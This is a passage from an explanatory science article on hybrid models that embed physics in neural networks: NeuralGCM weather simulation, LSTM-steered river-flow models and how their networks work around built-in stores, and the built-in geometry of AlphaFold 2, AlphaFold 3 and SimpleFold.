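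According to the supplement, the total also includes corrections for the solver's errors. The network can't move water between columns, but it can imitate transport by removing water from one and adding it to the next. If the coarse grid makes the solver carry 1 millimetre too little water into a column each day, the network can add the missing millimetre. This improves the forecast, but anyone who reads the output as precipitation minus evaporation will be wrong by 1 millimetre. In the same way, training adjusted the spring stiffnesses to make up for an unfinished solver. At 0.7 degrees, the diagnosed values were close to ERA5's, which suggests that such errors are small. At 1.4 degrees, they contained clear artefacts, whose cause Kochkov and colleagues could not establish.

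A weather model can also be interpretable without built-in equations. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) extracts interpretable features from GraphCast's internal activity. Altering one that represents tropical cyclones changed the forecast in a physically plausible way.

### Warmer oceans

Simulating future climates tests whether the solver helps beyond the training data. Kochkov and colleagues raised all sea temperatures by 1, 2 and 4 degrees. At 1 and 2 degrees of warming, the atmosphere responded broadly as in a conventional model, although the runs drifted. At 4 degrees, the response was unrealistic.

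Later versions did better. Chen and colleagues ran the rain version with seas up to 4 degrees warmer. Global changes in temperature and rain were similar to those in conventional models, but warming and winds high in the atmosphere differed. They used several runs per scenario and fixed the surface pressure, so the newer training may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Henn and colleagues ran the same tests on eight AI models from six groups. Over the historical period, most had smaller errors than a conventional model, though its developers had not tuned it to ERA5. Hybrid and fully learned models performed similarly. With seas 4 degrees warmer, NeuralGCM closely matched the conventional model, including the extra warming over land, while three fully learned models implausibly predicted that land would cool. DLESyM, another fully learned model, matched the conventional model about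 as well as NeuralGCM did, so a built-in solver is not the only way to get a plausible response. Nobody knows the true response to such warming, so the warmer-sea tests measure agreement with conventional models.

They also cover only part of climate change. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases and responds to warming only through the sea temperatures people give it. In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 announced a three-year project with Google to build NeuralGCM+, which will add an ocean, sea ice and more established physics. Ai2 expects the column design to help in a warmer climate because local processes are simpler to learn than the behaviour of the whole atmosphere. However, it still considers reliable projections an open research problem.

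## River-flow models steered by a neural network

In NeuralGCM, the network adds its own contribution to the solver's equations. Hydrologists have built hybrids that look more tightly constrained, because the network sets only the parameters of a river-flow model and the water can move only along routes that people wrote into it. If a fixed structure were enough to preserve the meaning of intermediate values, it should do so in these models.

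### Water stores and daily parameters

A conceptual rainfall-runoff model treats a river basin, the land that drains to one point on a river, as a few linked stores of water. Each store follows a daily balance:

change in S = P − E − Q

S is the water in the store, P is what enters it, E is what evaporates and Q is what flows out, all in millimetres of depth over the basin. In the simplest store, Q = S/k. If the store holds 100 millimetres and k is 20, then 5 millimetres flow out in a day. Water that leaves a store goes to another store, the air or the river, so the model conserves mass.

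The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a slightly altered version of the widely used HBV model, has five stores. The first holds snow until it melts. Rain and meltwater then enter the soil, except in heavy downpours, when the excess goes to a fast-flow store. Some of the soil's water evaporates, and some of the incoming water passes through:

outflow = inflow × (content/capacity)^β

If the soil is half full and β = 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes through it. This water goes to an interflow store and a baseflow store. The baseflow store drains slowly and keeps the river flowing in dry weather. The fast-flow, interflow and baseflow stores all drain into the river.

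Hydrologists normally fit SHM's eight parameters to each basin's records and then keep them constant. In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) computes new values for every day from the weather and fixed features of the basin, such as its slope and soil. An LSTM reads a time series step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The loss compares only simulated and measured streamflow, and its gradient passes back through SHM's stores to the network. One network is trained on hundreds of basins at once.

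The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect simulation has an NSE of 1, and one that always returns the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. If the measured flows are 1, 2 and 6 and the simulated ones are 1, 3 and 5, the NSE is 1 − 2/14 ≈ 0.86.

### The case for the hybrid

An LSTM can also predict streamflow directly, without any stores, and such networks are much more accurate than conventional models. But they don't output soil moisture, groundwater or evaporation unless they are trained on those quantities too. In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted both the accuracy and the extra outputs. They modified HBV, used a neural network to set its parameters, and trained the hybrid on 671 basins in the United States.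 In some versions, the network set a new value each day for β, for γ (a parameter they had added to the evaporation formula), or for both.

They then compared the model's output with other estimates for two quantities it had not trained on, evapotranspiration (evaporation plus the water that plants release) and the share of streamflow that comes from baseflow.

| Version | Median NSE for streamflow | Correlation for baseflow share | Median correlation for evapotranspiration |
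|---|---|---|---|
| Original HBV, parameters from the network | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
| Modified HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Daily β | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| Daily γ | 0.712 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
| Daily β and γ | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.848 |
| LSTM alone | 0.72 | none | none |

The best hybrid almost matches the LSTM on streamflow and agrees best with the estimates of evapotranspiration and baseflow. But models that predict streamflow better don't always agree better with these estimates. Letting β change daily improved the streamflow predictions but made the baseflow share less accurate. The original HBV matched the evapotranspiration data as well as the modified version with constant parameters, although its streamflow predictions were clearly worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither estimate is a direct measurement. The evapotranspiration data come from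 satellite images and a formula, and the baseflow estimate comes from streamflow records.

Shen (2025), a co-author of that study, told a workshop that a later version fully matches the LSTM. Shen also wrote in the slides that the built-in equations "constrain the learning to an interpretable scope".

In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, Ji, Song and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to the whole world. They trained and tested the model on 4,746 smaller basins, added a module that simulates flow down the river network, and checked the model on 61 large rivers it had not trained on. On the 28 less disturbed rivers, its estimates of mean annual runoff were off by an average of 32 millimetres, compared with 62 and 75 for two established global models. It was also the only model to capture much of the variation between rivers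 in how the ratio of streamflow to precipitation had changed.

From the model's internal flows, Ji and colleagues report that in some regions the share of precipitation that evaporates has shifted by about 20 percent in 20 years, and that changes in the baseflow share are even more widespread. Mass conservation supports the first finding, because over many years, water that doesn't leave through the river must mostly evaporate. Streamflow constrains the baseflow share less directly, since the model infers it from how quickly the flow rises and falls. The second finding therefore depends more on whether the baseflow store still behaves like groundwater after training.

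### A deliberately implausible model

A hybrid model may be nearly as accurate as a standalone LSTM because its stores describe the basin well, or because the LSTM that sets its parameters is responsible for most of the accuracy. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these explanations in *To bucket or not to bucket* by giving the network worse models to steer. They used 669 British basins and let every parameter vary daily.

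One replacement for SHM was a single store, which leaves out nearly all hydrology except the conservation of mass. The other was a deliberately unrealistic model in which rain first enters the baseflow store, moves up to the interflow store, and reaches the soil last, just before it flows into the river. A further check compared each hybrid's soil moisture with ERA5-Land, the land counterpart of ERA5.

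| Built-in model | Median NSE, constant parameters | Median NSE, daily parameters | Soil-moisture correlation of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Implausible model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The LSTM alone reached 0.87. With daily parameters, the implausible model predicted streamflow better than the ordinary SHM in 60 percent of the basins, and the single store did slightly better than the full SHM hybrid. Human interference with the rivers doesn't explain the pattern, which also appeared in 60 nearly natural basins. The scores there were 0.88 for the LSTM, 0.87 for the SHM hybrid, 0.88 for the single store and 0.82 for the implausible model, compared with 0.76 for SHM alone.

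The soil-moisture results weaken the usual argument for these hybrids. The correlation of 0.86 for soil moisture, a variable outside the training data, is weak evidence that the model works as designed, because the implausible model reached 0.85. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain this by the strong effect of rain and evaporation on soil moisture. Every version receives the same weather data, so almost any store fills in wet months and empties in dry ones. Correlation also ignores scale, so a store that varies between 10 and 20 millimetres can correlate perfectly with soil that holds between 100 and 200.

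The sound structure did keep some of its meaning. Soil moisture in the SHM hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in the ordinary SHM, so the network hadn't changed its timing much. In one basin the parameters followed the seasons plausibly, while in another they fluctuated rapidly, apparently to make up for processes that SHM lacks. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that daily parameters partly compromise the model's interpretability, and that the hybrid's remaining advantage is access to variables it wasn't trained to predict.

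Even that advantage is limited, because Lees and colleagues had earlier fitted a small extra model, called a probe, that read soil moisture from the LSTM's memory with a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil-moisture data for training.

### Why mass survives and meaning does not

The single store shows how a network can get around a structure without breaking its rules. Suppose the store holds 100 millimetres, no rain falls for three days, and evaporation is negligible. With k fixed at 20, the outflow has to decline slowly, from 5 millimetres to 4.75 and then 4.51. If the network can change k every day, it can produce flows of 5, 2 and 10 millimetres instead:

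| Day | Water in the store | k chosen by the network | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 95 | 47.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 93 | 9.3 | 10 |

In the British experiment, k could range from 1 to 500, so the network could release anything from a five-hundredth of the stored water to all of it. The network doesn't receive the store's level as an input, but it can estimate the level because it receives the same weather data. It can therefore calculate the streamflow itself and choose the k that releases that amount, in which case k no longer represents a drainage time.

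The balance still holds on each of the three days, because the store loses exactly what the river gains. Mass is always conserved here, which limits how much water can leave the store in total but does little to constrain when the water leaves or which store it passes through.

The same guarantee makes the hybrid less accurate where the rainfall data are wrong. Suppose 1,200 millimetres of rain fall on a basin in a year, 400 evaporate and 800 reach the river, but the data record only 700 millimetres of rain. Over many years, the hybrid cannot release more than 700 millimetres a year, whatever its parameters. Training can bring it closest to the true flow by reducing evaporation to zero, which makes its evaporation estimate wrong too. An LSTM without stores can learn to predict the full 800 millimetres.

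This seems to have happened in Britain. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also among the worst for the ordinary SHM, which suggests that the input data were faulty.

### Entropy and bypassed stores

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for a way to measure how much the network compensates for the built-in equations. If the equations and the data were perfect, constant parameters would be enough and the network would have nothing to do. Large variations suggest that it is correcting something. They measured the variation by its entropy,

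H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p is the probability density of the varying quantity x. For a parameter that varies evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. It is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01, so a lower value means a steadier parameter.

The entropy of all parameters together is misleading when models have different numbers of them. One extra parameter that varies independently within a range of 0.01 lowers the total by 4.6, even if the others vary as much as before. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore computed the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal values from which it produces its output, because all the networks in a comparison have the same number of these. By this measure, equations help if the hybrid's entropy is lower than that of the LSTM without stores and hinder if it is higher.

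They tested the measure on artificial streamflow generated by a known model, a single store with Q = S^1.2/24 and evaporation scaled by 0.8. All the hybrids fitted this flow almost perfectly, so they could not be distinguished by accuracy. When the equations were correct, the network recovered all three numbers, kept them nearly constant and had the lowest entropy. When the equations described a store with Q = S/k, the network varied k continually and had a higher entropy than the LSTM alone. When the equations contained an unnecessary threshold, the network set it to zero and still recovered the other values.

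The standalone LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the real British basins. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the implausible hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the single store. The SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 of 671 basins. The built-in equations therefore seem to have made the network's task harder in most basins.

These figures need some caution because the method is designed for models of equal accuracy, and the accuracies differed across the full set of basins. A low entropy also doesn't mean that the network follows the equations, since the implausible hybrid had the lowest median of the three. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found out why by plotting that hybrid's parameters and stores for one basin, number 73014.

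The network had bypassed two of the three stores. It adjusted the baseflow store's drainage so that the level hardly changed and water passed straight through. In the soil store, it varied the capacity to match the water content. If the soil holds 80 millimetres and the network sets the capacity to 80, the next 10 millimetres of rain overflow at once and become streamflow. The average capacity was 84 millimetres, compared with 399 in the version with constant parameters. This left roughly a single store with a delay, which describes the basin better than the original design and was easy for the network to produce.

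The network also changed the SHM hybrid's structure in this basin by leaving the baseflow store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The simulated streamflow looked much like that of the ordinary SHM, so nobody would have noticed the change from the output. Feng and colleagues name stream temperature as one use for the split between surface runoff and baseflow, but a temperature model that took its baseflow from this hybrid would receive a misleading value.

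Álvarez Chaves and colleagues still see a use for such hybrids. If a network repeatedly bypasses a store, that store may be unnecessary, and hydrologists can try a simpler model.

### Equifinality and additional measurements

Many different parameter sets can fit the same observations equally well, so the parameters are not identifiable. Hydrologists call this problem equifinality, and it is older than these hybrids. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026), which applies the approach to soils, calls reducing equifinality one of the key challenges in hybrid modelling. To reduce it, the paper adds terms to the loss that restrict the parameters.

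Feng and colleagues propose training on several variables. For example, a hybrid that simulates soil moisture can include satellite measurements of it in its loss. This would penalize some of the bypasses. A soil store whose capacity follows its content would have to match the observed changes in moisture as well as the streamflow.

However, each additional variable constrains only what it measures. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) discusses a hybrid model of the water and carbon cycles whose training targets include total evapotranspiration. This total combines water that plants release, evaporation from the soil, and evaporation of rain caught on leaves. The training data don't include these parts separately, so different networks can divide the same total differently. Similarly, NeuralGCM's water budget determines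 only precipitation minus evaporation.

### Constant parameters

The British experiments let every parameter change daily, which Feng and colleagues had advised against in 2022. They warned that a hybrid with too many daily parameters may become an LSTM variant, and said that groundwater drainage rates should stay constant. Their best version varies only β and γ. With constant parameters it still reaches 0.694, so daily changes account for only a small part of its accuracy.

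Constant parameters rule out the trick in the three-day example, because a store with a fixed k can't release water on demand. Their values can still be wrong, though. In the artificial test, the network correctly removed the threshold from the equations by holding it at zero, but a network could switch off a real process in the same way.

Letting only one parameter change daily can also concentrate the compensation in that parameter. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let only β vary in SHM, streamflow improved slightly over constant parameters, but the entropy was higher than with all eight varying. They interpret this as the network using a single parameter to correct the whole model. In the American hybrid, β is highest in October and lowest in March or April. Feng and colleagues suggest that it may reflect not only the soil but also deep groundwater, which makes a basin respond more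 strongly to rain but has no such effect in HBV.

The results for γ are more favourable. Varying it daily raised the correlation between the model's evapotranspiration and the satellite estimate from 0.787 to 0.833, although the loss contained only streamflow. Evapotranspiration probably would not have improved if the network had used γ only to correct the streamflow.

### Ungauged regions

Many rivers have no gauges, so hydrologists also need models that work in basins without streamflow records. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, tested this by leaving basins out of the training data. They first left out randomly chosen basins, which still had neighbours in it. They then divided the United States into seven regions and left out one whole region at a time. The table gives the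 median NSE with two sets of weather data, Maurer and Daymet.

| Basins left out | Weather data | LSTM | Hybrid with daily β and γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random basins | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random basins | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Whole regions | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Whole regions | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The hybrid was clearly better in whole regions without data, especially for long-term changes. When the test moved from random basins to whole regions, the LSTM's R² for ten-year trends in high flows fell from 0.76 to 0.27, while the hybrid's stayed at about 0.77. All the models did poorly on low flows. The hybrid also improved more with the Daymet data, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a possible bias in Maurer's precipitation data that a mass-conserving model can't correct.

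The hybrid's smaller loss of accuracy is the best evidence that the built-in structure still affects predictions after training. If the network had worked around that structure, the hybrid should have lost as much accuracy as the LSTM. But the benefit may come from restricting the network rather than from the hydrology itself. Feng and colleagues point out that a basin's features can influence the hybrid only through a few parameters, which forces the network to learn simpler relationships. An implausible hydrological model would impose a similar restriction, so running one through the same test could show how much the correct arrangement of stores matters.

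Frame (2022) tested other hybrids, which combined deep learning with the US National Water Model, and found that their performance degraded in ungauged basins, while pure deep-learning models showed no such decline. Frame found no evidence in favour of hybrids in any case studied.

### Extreme floods

Physical structure might also help predict floods larger than any in the training data. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, trained models on years in which each river stayed below the level it exceeds about once in five years, and tested them on the remaining years. The American hybrid with daily β and γ had a median NSE of 0.71, against 0.75 for the LSTM and 0.64 for HBV alone.

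For the rarer floods, the hybrid and the LSTM had similar errors, and retraining with different random starting weights changed which model was more accurate. For the rarest, the typical error was close to 60 percent, so neither model was satisfactory. The hybrid did slightly better overall on the most extreme events because the LSTM can't predict flows above a fixed maximum. The LSTM's output layer adds up internal values that can't exceed 1, so its trained weights set the maximum, which was 84 millimetres a day in this experiment. Some rivers in the Pacific Northwest exceeded that. The hybrid has no such limit because its stores can hold any amount of water and must eventually release it.

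MHPI's *δHBV1.1p-hydroDL*, a 2026 summary from Shen's research group, reports a clearer advantage. An updated hybrid beat the LSTM on floods that occur at most once every five years, and had smaller peak errors for 80 percent of those that occur at most once every 50 years. The choice of loss function affected this hybrid more than the LSTM, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The group also found that more daily parameters improved flood predictions and hardly changed the untrained variables. This suggests that these variables are stable, but the British soil-moisture results show that such variables can look right even when the model's structure is wrong.

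The 2025 study also found why the hybrid underestimated some floods. In two Oregon basins, the recorded precipitation was less than the river's flow, perhaps because the gauges missed some rain or because snow was melting. In other basins there was enough rain, but HBV passes all of it through stores that flatten the peak. The network could have reduced this effect by changing β further, but β was already at the limit of its permitted range. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest a wider range or more daily parameters, but warn that the added flexibility may make the model harder to interpret.

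## AlphaFold's built-in geometry and its later removal

DeepMind built much of the geometry of proteins into AlphaFold 2, which won a protein structure prediction contest in 2020. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, lacks a large part of that built-in geometry, and Apple's SimpleFold, released in 2025, does without nearly all of it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists want to compute it from the sequence of residues. Most prediction programs also use an alignment of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, the residues there probably touch.

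Earlier programs estimated the distances between residues, and a separate physics program then searched for a matching shape. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), sometimes no shape could match all the estimated distances. AlphaFold 2 instead uses one jointly trained network to predict atom positions from the sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median backbone error in the contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

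### Triangles, frames and torsion angles

The first part of AlphaFold 2 stores a list of numbers for every pair of residues, the pair representation. Distances among three points limit one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C are between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. The designers therefore arranged the calculation in triangles. To revise the entry for residues i and j, one operation goes through every third residue k and adds up

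Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where the network computes a from the entry for i and k, and b from the entry for j and k. A second operation, triangle attention, gives some third residues more weight than others. Jumper and colleagues found that either operation alone produced accurate structures, and that the two together did better.

The pair entries are learned numbers, not distances, so nothing forces them to obey the triangle inequality. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi (2021) sees a general lesson in this. His own group had tried to enforce such inequalities mathematically, whereas AlphaFold 2 only makes it easy for related pairs to exchange information. An additional loss trains the network to predict distances from the entries, which ties them to their intended meaning.

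The second part, the structure module, treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid body. A frame T, made up of a rotation and a position, places this body in space. All the bodies start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves them apart in several rounds. For the side chains, the network predicts torsion angles, which describe how far each group of atoms turns around a bond.

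In every round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention. Attention, the central operation of modern language models, computes a score for every pair of residues and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights. Apart from scaling factors, the score here is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ + bᵢⱼ − γ Σₚ ‖Tᵢuᵢₚ − Tⱼwⱼₚ‖²

The first term measures how well two learned lists of numbers match, and b comes from the pair representation. For the last term, the network computes several points, u and w, in each residue's own coordinates, and the frames convert them to shared coordinates. For example, if the network places one of residue i's points 5 ångströms in front of it, residue j gets a higher score when one of its own points lies there.

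Turning or shifting the whole protein doesn't change the distance between the two points in each difference, so the scores don't depend on the protein's orientation, whatever values training gives the parameters. The module also moves each residue relative to that residue's own frame, so turning all the starting frames together turns the predicted structure by the same amount and changes nothing else.

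The main loss, the frame-aligned point error, compares atom positions as measured from each residue in turn. It averages

min( ‖Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ − T*ₖ⁻¹x*ᵢ‖, cap )

over all frames k and atoms i. The stars mark the true structure, T⁻¹ converts a position x to the residue's own coordinates, and the cap limits the influence of large errors. A structure and its mirror image have identical internal distances, but this loss distinguishes them.

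### Guarantees and ablations

The structure module moves each residue's frame independently, so nothing in it keeps the chain connected. The designers accepted this because moving one residue in a connected chain would also move every residue after it. Jumper and colleagues observed that the network often breaks the chain while refining the structure.

| Property | How AlphaFold 2 handles it |
|---|---|
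| Shape of each residue's backbone | guaranteed by the rigid frame |
| Bond lengths and angles within side chains | guaranteed, since only torsion angles vary |
| Same structure for any orientation | guaranteed by invariant attention and local updates |
| Pair entries that fit together | encouraged by the triangle operations |
| Intact bonds between residues | encouraged by a penalty late in training, then enforced by a physics program |

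The final physics step removes impossible bonds but does not improve the accuracy scores.

In December 2020, before DeepMind had published the system's details, Dauparas and Fuchs named its built-in rotational symmetry as a likely reason for its success (*AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance*, 2020). Jumper and colleagues later tested versions with parts removed. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed their paper, was shocked by how little accuracy the network lost without invariant point attention. That version outputs positions in one fixed coordinate system.

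Accuracy fell considerably only when recycling, which feeds the network's output back through the whole network up to three more times, was also removed. AlQuraishi thought that removing recycling alone did little harm either. A reader of his post objected that the published results show a large drop, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy. Recycling can evidently make up for much of the loss of invariant attention, but it is less clear that invariant attention can make up for the loss of recycling.

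Pair processing seems harder to replace. *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, cites tests of ESMFold, a predictor that uses a protein language model instead of an alignment. Removing ESMFold's pair processing did more damage than reducing its structure module to a trivial one.

The network's intermediate values could still be interpreted as protein structures. Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a separate structure module to each of its 48 blocks. With recycling, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein, which improved smoothly after the first few blocks. The right shape appeared almost at once for one protein, but the network kept rearranging the parts of a difficult SARS-CoV-2 protein until nearly the last block.

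### What AlphaFold 3 removed and kept

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules known as ligands, which include most drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model that works directly on atom coordinates. They dropped the residue frames, the torsion angles, the built-in rotational symmetry and the penalties for impossible bonds.

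The developers' main reason for removing the built-in geometry was generality. Frames and torsion angles suit the 20 standard amino acids, but a ligand can have almost any arrangement of atoms, and every exception would have made the program more complicated. The penalties had also needed careful tuning, and the earlier experiments had shown that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy.

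Diffusion replaced the lost constraints. During training, the program adds random noise to known atom positions and the network learns to recover the originals. Weak noise trains it to get details such as bond lengths right, and strong noise trains it to find the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The diffusion model also avoids a problem with averaging. Suppose an atom can lie in either of two places 2 ångströms apart. A network trained to minimize squared error would put it halfway between them, where its bonds have the wrong lengths. A diffusion model picks one of the two places, so the local geometry can be sharply defined even when the position is uncertain. AlphaFold 3 learns rotational symmetry from training examples in random orientations.

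Abramson and colleagues kept the pair representation and its 48 blocks of largely unchanged triangle operations, but reduced the alignment processing to four simpler blocks. Overall, they removed most of the engineered structure that restricted the output and kept the part that organizes the flow of information about residues.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on both single proteins and complexes. It also placed about 81 percent of the ligands in the PoseBusters benchmark within 2 ångströms of their measured position (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). The previous best method that also had to find the binding site itself reached 38 percent. The training data and other parts of the network had changed too, so these gains don't measure the effect of removing the geometry.

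### Wrong mirror images, clashes and invented structure

Many molecules have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. A drug may work in only one of these forms. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the correct form, yet 4.4 percent of its predictions on the PoseBusters benchmark had the wrong one. AlphaFold 2 has no directly comparable figure because it could not predict ligands.

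The error persisted even though the ranking penalized it heavily. For each complex, Abramson and colleagues generated 25 predictions and ranked them by a confidence score, which they divided by 100 if the ligand had the wrong chirality or overlapped with the protein. A faulty prediction could then rank first only if practically all 25 were faulty.

Predicted atoms also sometimes overlap, and in complexes of identical chains, entire chains have overlapped. Penalizing overlaps when ranking predictions made them rarer. Almost all the remaining overlaps occur in complexes with more than 2,000 residues and more than 100 nucleotides of DNA or RNA.

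A third problem comes from the diffusion model. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3 tended to generate plausible but false compact structures there. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 learned to draw these stretches as ribbons too. It usually gives very low confidence to the false structures that remain.

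Ranking can only choose among finished predictions, while steering, also called guidance, corrects the atoms' positions during noise removal. After each step, the program also moves the atoms by gradient descent on a penalty E.

Suppose two atoms are 2 ångströms apart but should be at least 3 apart, and the penalty is E = ½(3 − d)² for distances d below 3. A gradient step of size 0.25 moves each atom 0.25 ångströms away from the other, which increases the distance to 2.5. Boltz-1, an open model built much like AlphaFold 3, later gained steering of this kind, without retraining, to correct overlaps, wrong chirality and other faults. Correcting early has an advantage over the final repair in AlphaFold 2, because small movements of a finished molecule rarely turn it into its mirror image. But the network's own steps can counteract the penalty, so it enforces geometry less strictly than a rigid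 frame does.

### SimpleFold and its teachers

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a predictor needs the remaining engineered parts. Its network consists of standard transformer blocks, the attention-based units of language models, and is trained by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. It has no alignment, pair representation or triangle operations. ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, converts the sequence into the network's input.

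| Engineered part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of related proteins | yes | yes, with less processing | no |
| Pair representation with triangle operations | yes | yes | no |
| Residue frames and torsion angles | yes | no | no |
| Built-in rotational symmetry | yes | no | no |
| Training penalties for impossible bonds | yes | no | no |

Some chemistry remains. SimpleFold's inputs include atom types, charges and a typical shape for each amino acid, which a rule-based chemistry program supplies.

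Rotational symmetry can be hard to learn from examples. According to Blopig, standard attention compares positions through products of sines and cosines, which add up to the cosine of their difference along each axis. For small differences, cos(x) is about 1 − x²/2, so the sum over three axes depends almost entirely on distance. For two atoms one unit apart, the sum is 2.54 if they are separated along an axis and 2.51 if they are separated along the diagonal. At three units, the sums are 1.01 and −0.48. The network therefore has to learn a scale on which the distances that matter are small.

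The table shows average scores on two standard test sets. The TM-score compares overall shape, and the LDDT compares local distances between atoms. For both, 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | CAMEO22, TM-score | CAMEO22, LDDT | CASP14, TM-score | CASP14, LDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.778 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.792 | 0.701 | 0.637 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.666 |
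| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.537 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test set, CAMEO22, and is about 15 percent behind on CASP14. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it also replaces the alignment with an ESM language model, but it keeps pair processing and residue frames. SimpleFold scores slightly lower than ESMFold on CAMEO22 and slightly higher on CASP14. Blopig suspects that general networks can learn the overall shape but that fine details will still need special geometry. This fits the CAMEO22 results, where SimpleFold is further behind AlphaFold 2 in local accuracy than in overall shape, but not the CASP14 results, where it is about equally behind in both.

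The largest SimpleFold model learned from about nine million structures. Only 160,000 were measured in laboratories, and AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest. Both models have triangle operations and frames, so SimpleFold may have learned the results of their built-in geometry without containing it. The accuracy of a mid-sized version also tended to rise as Wang and colleagues added predicted structures to the measured ones in its training data.

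Three quarters of the examples in AlphaFold 2's final training were also predictions, made by an earlier version of itself. But that earlier version had the same engineered design and had learned from structures measured in the laboratory, and Jumper and colleagues say that training on those structures alone was enough for high accuracy. SimpleFold shows that a general network can learn most of what more structured networks have learned when it trains on their predictions. Showing that it doesn't need those predictions would require training both kinds of network on the same measured structures and getting similar accuracy.

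SimpleFold's language model, ESM2, was trained on a huge number of protein sequences and learned which residues tend to occur together. This is much of the information an alignment contains. SimpleFold therefore does not use an alignment for each protein, but it still relies on evolutionary data.

Protein design has also moved away from built-in geometry. *Proteína* (Geffner, Didi and colleagues, 2025) generates new protein backbones without using frames or built-in rotational symmetry. Its triangle operations are optional. The model achieved top results without them, and leaving them out made it practical to generate backbones of up to 800 residues. Its training data consisted of up to 21 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

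### Altered binding sites

All these systems learn from known structures, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that they have learned how atoms attract and repel one another. Masters and colleagues tested whether they had by altering proteins so that a ligand should bind less well or not at all. They ran the test on AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, the similar model Chai-1, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which still has residue frames and built-in rotational symmetry.

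The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP and ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Replacement | Predicted position of ATP | Bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct site in all four models | 61% |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | nearly unchanged in all four | 42% |
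| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | still fully in the pocket in two models, shifted but nearby in the others | 0% |
| Residues with dissimilar size and polarity | original site in all four | 0% |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation also kept the ATP bound much of the time. The last two rows show clear failures, and several of those predictions contained overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues ran a larger test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among the high-confidence predictions, 78 percent had the ligand in the right place when nothing was changed, and 42 to 52 percent still had it there after the binding site was disrupted.

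RoseTTAFold All-Atom was one of the two models that left the ATP among the bulky residues. Its symmetry guarantees that the prediction rotates with the protein, but does not help determine whether ATP belongs in the pocket. Steering would not have helped in the glycine case either, because the predictions contained no obvious overlaps to correct.

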